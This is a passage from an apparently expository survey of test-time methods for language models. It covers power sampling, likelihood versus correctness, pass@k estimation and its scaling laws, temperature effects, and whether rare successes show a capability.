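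Azizi and colleagues' method generates 64 candidate answers in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 18.2 times for Metropolis–Hastings.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still uses Metropolis–Hastings, but only near tokens where the model is uncertain. On HumanEval, 56.7% of blocks contained no such token, so the sampler could skip the Metropolis–Hastings step for them. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler when both used the same software.

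These methods mainly improve speed. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they and the original sampler all score between about 74% and 76% on MATH500.

Azizi and colleagues also found a case where sharpening lowered accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a model tuned for reasoning, passed 46.8% of HumanEval tasks at temperature 1, but 40.8% at temperature 0.25 and 45.7% with Metropolis–Hastings. They suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes such a model end its reasoning too early. With their own sampler, which raises α gradually over the first 100 tokens, the model passed 50.6%.

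It is doubtful that any of these programs samples from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that as α rises, Metropolis–Hastings behaves almost like hill climbing, accepting a new text if it is more likely than the current one and otherwise keeping the current one. In the parallel method, about eight of the 64 candidates carried nearly all the weight within 64 tokens. The likelihood of that method's outputs also hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although a larger α should have raised it.

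Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder program that keeps and copies the most likely partial answers at regular intervals. It reproduced most of the gains. They also trained a model to match the power distribution far more closely than the samplers do. The trained model beat low-temperature sampling only when the original model was already reasonably good at the task.

The improvement therefore seems to come from picking likely texts, and the exact shape of the distribution matters less. Picking while the text is still being written helps. When Azizi and colleagues drew 64 finished answers and kept the most likely one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.4% on MATH500, compared with 76.1% for their sampler.

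### When sharpening raises quality

A short calculation shows when a slightly larger α will improve the average output. Let f(y) be the quality of an output, and let E_α denote an average over the power distribution. Differentiating the logarithm of P_α with respect to α gives

d log P_α(y) / dα = log P(y) − E_α[log P]

An output therefore gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average, and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by f(y) × P_α(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

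d E_α[f] / dα = E_α[f × log P] − E_α[f] × E_α[log P] = Cov_α(f, log P)

The rate at which average quality changes with α equals the covariance of quality and log-likelihood, an identity that Zenn and Geiping state in *When are likely answers right?*. If f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the success rate at the current α, the covariance becomes

s × (1 − s) × (average log-likelihood of correct outputs − average log-likelihood of wrong outputs)

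So more sharpening raises accuracy exactly when correct outputs are, on average, more likely than wrong ones. All the averages are over outputs for the same prompt.

The sign of the covariance can change as α grows. The DIVIDED case has ten correct wordings at 0.05 each and one wrong wording at 0.20. If the remaining 0.30 consists of 30 other wrong outputs at 0.01 each, a little sharpening suppresses those 30, and the success rate rises from 50% to about 51% at α = 1.2. Beyond that, the wrong wording at 0.20 gains more than the ten correct ones, and the success rate falls to 37% at α = 2 and 4% at α = 4. In the RARE case, the success rate falls from the start, as it did with the exponent γ.

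### Across questions and within one question

Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how likelihood relates to correctness, which has to be measured. Zenn and Geiping studied this with 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half had received further training. They gave the models up to 500 questions from each of six datasets: MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the medical test MedQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

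Zenn and Geiping compared likelihood and correctness at four levels, using eight decoding methods. Four of the methods adjust one token at a time: low temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and drawing N samples and keeping the most likely one both try to find the mode, the single most likely output. The other two are the power samplers of Ji and colleagues and of Azizi and colleagues.

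| What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one dataset | Likelier answers are usually more often correct |
| Different settings of one method | Likelier outputs, but often less accurate ones |
| Different methods | No method reliably beats low temperature |
| Different answers to one question | Correlation centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

Across the questions of a dataset, likelihood was often informative. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was close to perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on four other datasets. It was negative on IFEval, as was generally the case for base models on that dataset. Models with further training showed mostly positive correlations. The decoding method made little difference, and correlations tended to be higher where accuracy was higher.

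Zenn and Geiping obtained the near-perfect correlation by sorting the answers into ten groups by likelihood and correlating the group averages, which removes most of the scatter between individual answers. Rank correlations on individual answers showed the same pattern but were weaker, and dividing the log-likelihood by length changed them little.

Changing a method's settings nearly always produced likelier outputs, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Zenn and Geiping also gave each method its best setting and compared it with plain sampling at temperature 0.25. The power samplers consistently produced likelier texts than this baseline, but not consistently more accurate ones.

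The within-question comparison measured the correlation between likelihood and correctness across 32 answers to each question, sampled at temperature 0.25. The correlations were spread evenly on both sides of zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500.

Likelihood can predict correctness across questions without helping to choose among answers to the same question. Suppose a model's answers to an easy question all have a log-likelihood of −20 and are right 90% of the time, while its answers to a hard question all have a log-likelihood of −60 and are right 10% of the time. Likelihood then identifies the easier question but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question. Sharpening chooses among answers to the same question, so the covariance identity uses the within-question correlation. When that correlation is weak, there is also little reason to weight votes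 by likelihood in self-consistency.

These results are consistent with the large gains from lowering the temperature. Zenn and Geiping drew their 32 answers at temperature 0.25, where the distribution was already sharp. A correlation near zero implies that sharpening it further would do little on average, but lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 could still help. This fits Karan and Du's results, in which accuracy on MATH500 stayed fairly stable once α had reached 2.

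When Zenn and Geiping trained base models on samples from the power samplers, the models often improved on MATH500, but results elsewhere were mixed. Power sampling's best-known results are also on MATH500, so they may not carry over to other tasks.

The correlation within a question tended to be more positive when more of the 32 answers were correct. Sharpening is therefore more likely to help on questions the model usually gets right than on those where correct answers are rare. However, individual questions differed widely.

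The study provides little evidence about models that reason at length. Because the power samplers are slow, Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models. When they switched it on, the models often ran out of tokens before answering.

### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling with a longer limit of 8,192 tokens and harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students that has 30 problems a year. They used Karan and Du's sampler with α = 4 on two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and compared it with versions of each that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

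| | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, 4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling scored below greedy decoding in three of the four comparisons and matched it in the fourth. Greedy decoding ran only once on each set, so one more solved problem would have added 3.3 points. The power sampling and temperature 0.6 results are averages over eight runs. The differences from greedy decoding are too small to show that power sampling is worse, but they show no sign of the gains seen on MATH500. Reinforcement learning stayed 5 to 14 points ahead.

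On MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found an improvement of 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at temperature 0.6 for the two Qwen models and a small Llama model. That was only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 87% for Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the difference arises because Karan and Du measured from temperature 1. Measured from temperature 0.25, their figure would be 61%.

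The longer answers on AIME may have hurt the sampler as well as the model. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 3,248 tokens per answer, nearly five times the length of the answers in Karan and Du's experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rounds per block, which at a limit of 8,192 tokens implies blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more rounds. The test therefore shows that this sampler failed at this compute budget. A more thorough sampler might do better, but it would need more compute, and answers this long already take a lot of compute to resample.

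More of the outputs were also unusable. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% with standard sampling to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a text starts to repeat itself, each further repetition is easy to predict, so a sampler that favours likely texts will probably tend to keep repetitive ones.

Power sampling did not help Qwen3-4B-Base solve a wider range of problems, even where accuracy improved. Over eight runs on MATH500, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with standard sampling. The higher accuracy came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably.

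On AIME, Zhang and colleagues also tried resampling only at positions where they expected the trained model's choices to differ most from the base model's. Across 120 problems from four years, single-attempt accuracy barely changed, at 9.8% compared with 10.0% for standard sampling. But the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30.0% to 24.2%, so the method missed some correct answers that the base model had occasionally found.

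## Repeated sampling and the pass@k measure

Researchers measure occasional successes, like the base model's on AIME, with pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct.

### One problem

With a success rate of p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, and listed three problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The table applies the formula to these probabilities and to the RARE case.

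| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 (RARE) | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, about 0.7/p attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) defines a problem's hardness as the number of attempts needed for that 63% chance. In the RARE case, the hardness is about 50.

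The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. It also counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct, even if no one could tell which, so it describes a user with an exact evaluator. Practical selection methods often do much worse.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, so one attempt is a whole run. Some tasks need longer runs rather than more runs. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore extends pass@k to account for both the number of runs and the number of interaction rounds allowed in each.

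### Estimating pass@k from a set of samples

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and note whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and, for values of k up to 100, calculated

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The idea is that any k of the n samples could have been the k attempts. There are C(n, k) such sets, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of sets in which every attempt failed. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 sets, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

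This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, for any n of at least k. Any given set of k samples contains only failures with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share of sets with only failures also averages (1 − p)ᵏ over many repeated experiments.

Plugging the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k may be simpler, but the resulting estimate is too low on average. In the example, it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. To see the bias in a small case, suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and an experimenter draws two samples.

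| Correct samples | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The bias arises because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so an observed rate that is too low reduces the estimate more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Chen and colleagues describe the plug-in method as drawing k samples from the pool with replacement, which means one failure can count several times. They found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. With this method, drawing more samples could by itself make a model appear to improve.

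Using every sample also matters when k is 1. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game-building tasks. The model solved 11 tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three, which the study reports as pass rates of 37.9%, 58.6% and 62.1%. But it solved ten tasks in all three attempts, so on the first attempt it solved only one of the eight tasks with mixed results. Averaging over all three attempts would put pass@1 between 44% and 52%, so much of the apparent jump from one attempt to two was due to bad luck in the first.

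### What an average conceals

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and its pass@1 is a poor predictor of how much that average grows with k. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 10% on two benchmarks. If it solves every problem in the first with probability p = 0.1 per sample, its pass@50 there is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If it always solves a tenth of the problems in the second and never solves the rest, its pass@50 there is still 10%.

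Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in real software projects and asked eleven current agents to find and repair them without telling the agents what the flaws were. Each agent made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The table shows results for three of the agents, and its last three columns give numbers of tasks.

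| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

If all 250 tasks had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, its pass@4 would have been about 99%. GPT-6 Astra had the most tasks solved on every attempt but gained the least from retries, because there were few tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra with one attempt but overtook it with four. Four attempts by the DeepSeek agent cost about 16 cents on average, while a single attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87.

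An agent may have been able to do some of the tasks it never solved. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure when the company's service declined the request, for example because of a safety filter. If a filter blocked a task every time, the results would look the same as if the agent couldn't do it.

For many uses, reliability matters more than an occasional success. *Bank-World* (2026) measures reliability with passᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ for a problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p. In one of its settings, agents made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The agents based on Grok and Sol, models from xAI and OpenAI, each solved 20 tasks at least once, for a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol solved eight tasks on all eight attempts and Grok solved only one, so their pass⁸ scores were 32% and 4%.

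The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how much a model can do but does not do consistently. Further training might turn occasional successes into regular ones, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits performance after training.

### Coverage over thousands of attempts

The 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys* measured pass@k at much larger values of k than most benchmarks do. Brown and colleagues had two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 make 10,000 attempts per problem at school-level word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). On the fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, they limited DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to 250 attempts per bug because each attempt involved a long exchange with software tools. They measured coverage, the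 share of problems solved by at least one sample, which equals the average pass@k across problems.

Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% to 56%, which put a fairly weak model ahead of the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests were unreliable and could pass or fail the same fix on different runs, so more attempts made it more likely that a wrong fix would pass by chance. Leaving these bugs out gave similar results.

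Some of the largest gains came from very weak models. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, more than ten times smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, although some of those successes may have been guesses, since only the final answer counted.

Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For the same amount of computation, the better model size depended on the benchmark. The smaller Llama model covered more problems than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one nearly always did better on CodeContests.

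Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to coverage c as a function of the number of attempts:

c ≈ exp(−a × k⁻ᵇ)

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and task. Taking logarithms gives −log c ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ, which is a power law: multiplying k by ten always divides −log c by the same factor. The two SWE-bench Lite results imply a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. That curve predicts 27% coverage for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. The fit was worse elsewhere, most noticeably for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH.

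Coverage curves for models from the same family also had similar shapes when plotted against k on a logarithmic scale. The curves were shifted sideways from one another, so a weaker model needed roughly a constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is puzzling because individual problems don't follow one. For a single problem, when pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is approximately the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the exponential curves of many problems can average to a power law.

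After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k, and has probably not solved those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have a p below about 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is about 1/k. The exact average is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so the failure rate is 9.1% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 100. Ten times as many attempts cut failures by only a factor of about nine. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance of failure would have fallen from about one in a thousand to less than one in 10³⁰. On the benchmark, hard problems make up more and more of the remaining failures, which slows the average improvement.

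More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b − 1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of factorials, and pass@k is the benchmark average. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law implies that kind of density near zero. A smaller b means that more of the problems are extremely hard, which makes the curve flatter.

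The data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues reused the results of Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, along with a set of repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to answer harmful requests. Results for individual problems and requests followed exponential curves, while the averages usually followed power laws. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, as its average under jailbreaking improved faster than a power law. Every harmful request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average's improvement.

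On a benchmark with a fixed number of problems, no power law can continue indefinitely as k grows. Once k is far above 1/p for the hardest solvable problem, the remaining failures on solvable problems decrease exponentially. If some problems have a p of zero, coverage levels off below 100%.

### Forecasting from few samples

A company with a billion users may need to know about a failure that occurs once in a million attempts, but testers can rarely draw that many samples. The unbiased estimator needs at least k samples per problem, so it cannot be used for such large k. The usual alternative is to measure pass@k for small k, plot −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic scales, and extend a straight line to larger k.

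In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) identify several faults in this method. The points on the plot all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law may also hold only for values of k beyond those measured. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

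It works better to estimate how p varies across problems and calculate pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues took this approach by sorting problems into bins according to their observed success rates. On synthetic data with a known answer, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning led to underestimates at large k, and replaced it with a direct fit:

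1. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
2. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely.
3. They average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution.

For example, if p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, its average is 0.1, as in the two invented benchmarks above. Pass@50 is then 72%, between their 99.5% and 10%, and pass@500 is 91%.

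The method also samples problems unevenly, always choosing the one with the fewest successes so far. At large k, whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects pass@k, but the difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 affects it a great deal. Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), using 10,000 recorded samples per problem as the reference. When limited to 10,000 samples for a whole dataset, the method gave the forecasts closest to the reference. They could not tell how much of the benefit on these datasets came from uneven sampling and how much from the better fit, although uneven sampling clearly helped in some simulations.

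These forecasts depend on what the beta distribution assumes about problems with no observed successes. The distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted coverage always approaches 100% as k grows. If a model has no realistic chance of solving some problems, the forecast will be too high. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

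A forecast also applies only to the models behind it. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI estimated that further attempts with the models of the time would probably not raise this share above 70%. Newer models have since gone well beyond that. Repeated runs can show early signs of progress. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in ten extra runs on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached a pass@10 of 38%, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

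### Temperature

Raising the temperature often lowers pass@1 and raises pass@k. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures.

Diversity alone cannot explain why the best temperature for a benchmark can change with k. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on k and p, the probability that one sample is correct. It rises with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for every k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) concludes that a benchmark's best temperature can change with k only because its problems respond differently to temperature.

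*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes how repeated sampling favours high temperatures. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.5 to 0.4 on an easy problem and raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard one. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate falls by 4.5 points. With 100 attempts at each, the model is still almost certain to solve the easy problem at least once, and its chance of doing so on the hard one (pass@100) rises from 63% to 87%.

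Jeong gives an example in which half the problems are easy and half are hard. At temperature t, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on an easy problem and 0.25 + 0.15t on a hard one. The best temperature between 0 and 1 is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to 37.5% but increases pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%.

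The best temperature does not always rise with k. In another of Jeong's examples, a fifth of the problems have p = 0.7 − 0.6t and the rest have p = 0.2 + 0.6t. The best temperature falls from 1 for a single attempt to 0.72 for three, and approaches 0.42 as k grows. Jeong proves that, when each pass@k curve has a single peak, the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if raising the temperature gives problems with a lower p a larger proportional benefit, or a smaller proportional loss. Whether real models meet that condition has to be tested.

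#### How problems respond to temperature

Orly and colleagues measured p directly, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They tested four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), a model gives the same answer every time, so p is either 0 or 1. When the greedy answer was correct, p fell from 1 as the temperature rose. When it was wrong, p typically rose from 0 to a single peak and then fell. The problems of interest in the RARE case belong to the second group, since greedy decoding never solves them.

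Harder questions had a narrower range of good temperatures and shared fewer of them with each other, though both effects grew slowly with difficulty. This suggests dividing the attempts among several temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated that the best possible division would be about 10% better than any fixed temperature for at least some values of k. Much of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature vary with k.

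*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) makes a stronger case for mixing temperatures. The researchers drew 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from four small Qwen3 models. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the models solved different hard questions at different temperatures. The share of questions solved was 7.3 percentage points higher with all the samples pooled than with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6.

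Pooling also used about 12 times as many samples. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers raised the number of samples at a single temperature to 13,312 for one model on AIME 2025. The model reached some new correct answers, but another model judged the reasoning behind them invalid, so the researchers counted them as guesses.

Some of the differences between temperatures may be chance. In the case study, a model solved a question in two of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If p were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about 14% of the time. Across many hard questions and 12 temperatures, such gaps should appear fairly often even if p is the same.

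Training can also make temperature matter less. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that higher temperatures lowered a small Qwen model's success rate on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. After reinforcement learning, the model's success rates hardly depended on temperature.

### Variety from prompts and from other models

Many leading models no longer accept a temperature setting, so their users have to vary something else, such as the prompt. Using several prompts can raise pass@k without changing pass@1. Suppose each attempt with prompt A has a 30% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the rest, while prompt B does the reverse. Each prompt has a pass@1 of 15%. Ten attempts with one prompt solve 49% of the problems on average, whereas five attempts with each solve 83%. Mixing helps here only because the user doesn't know which prompt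 suits each problem. If they did, they would use that prompt for every attempt.

Small changes at the start of an answer can have a similar effect. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) varied the first token of a model's reasoning and compared the results with sampling at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6. Varying the first token gave a higher pass@k for 8 to 32 attempts and largely preserved pass@1, which the higher temperatures tended to reduce. With 64 attempts, the higher temperatures sometimes did as well. A different first token can start a different line of reasoning without the randomness that a high temperature adds to every later step.

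Without such changes, extra samples may mostly repeat one another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues drew eight responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 128 graph-colouring problems with several valid answers. All 1,024 responses were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of 1.16 different colourings. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 responses contained between one and four of them.

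This repetition does not lower pass@k, since one correct answer is enough, but it matters to users who want a choice of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining responses from two models covered more of the solutions than either model alone, because different models tend to produce different ones. Raising the temperature could also bring out more solutions, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

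Several models together can also solve more problems than one alone. In CWE-bench, the three agents with the highest pass@1 solved 198, 197 and 193 of the 250 tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. But together they had 12 attempts per task, compared with four for each agent alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) provides a fairer comparison by keeping the number of attempts the same. If two agents each run three times on a task and succeed c and c′ times, the estimated chance that one attempt by each will include a success is

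1 − (3 − c)(3 − c′) / 9

The study compares one attempt by each of two agents with pass@2 for a single agent, which is 1 − C(3 − c, 2) / 3 when c of three runs succeed. If one agent always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, and the other agent does the reverse, each agent alone has a pass@2 of 50%, while one attempt by each solves both tasks.

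## When a rare success counts as a capability

Researchers disagree about whether a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has the ability to solve it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@k to measure reasoning capability, on the grounds that it tests whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in the model's output distribution. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, argue that pass@k at large k fails to separate ability from chance, because even a very weak model would produce a correct answer with enough attempts.

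Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that capability testing has grown quickly while the concept has gone unexamined. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across similar test items, so a single result can't show whether a model has one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success rate to separate ability from lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires only that average performance be significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. In the RARE case, where 2% of attempts succeed, the model would fall below most minimum rates but could still be well above a baseline.

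### What a guesser would score

A random guesser answers a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 90% for eight attempts and 94% for ten. With m equally likely answers, pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
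| 30 | 3.3% | 24% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on AIME) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 64% |

Dragoi and colleagues report that the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Random guessing would have done the same, so this score is no evidence that the model can do the problems.

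Guessing is very unlikely to work when a program has to pass many tests. If each of 20 tests expects a particular whole number from 0 to 99, random outputs have a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing them all, and even a billion attempts would almost certainly fail. Weak tests are a bigger risk than lucky guesses. If all 20 tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" will pass.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates benchmarks from 0 to 3 for how easy they are to guess. Tasks that require working code or a floating-point number get a 0, and those where guessing succeeds less than about 10% of the time get a 1, meaning the problem is minimal. That scale may be reasonable for single attempts, but a guesser who succeeds 5% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100). Some researchers remove the questions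 that are easiest to guess. *ProxyThinker* (2025) dropped all multiple-choice questions from a visual mathematics test before computing pass@k, which left 114 problems.

Uniform guessing is often too weak a baseline. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rule out implausible options or favour common answers such as 0 and 1. A fairer baseline would be how often the same model gives the correct answer when the question lacks the details needed to work it out.

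Whether a rare success is evidence of a capability can depend on how often guessing would succeed. Suppose two of 100 attempts are correct. With 30 possible answers, uniform guessing would average 3.3 correct attempts, so the model has done no better than chance. With 1,000 possible answers, guessing would get two or more right only about 0.5% of the time. That is good evidence of capability if the problem was chosen in advance, but in a set of 200 such problems, guessing would produce this result on about one.

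### Checking the reasoning

A right answer is weak evidence of ability if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer and the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) are both correct. If d of n samples meet this standard, the estimate is

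CoT-pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

CoT-pass@k uses the usual pass@k estimator but replaces the number of correct answers with d, the number of samples with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If three of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those three has correct reasoning, pass@5 is 92% and CoT-pass@5 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Reading every solution would have taken too long, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times. They report results under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of the judgments are favourable. They also checked by hand the judgments on some of the hardest problems.

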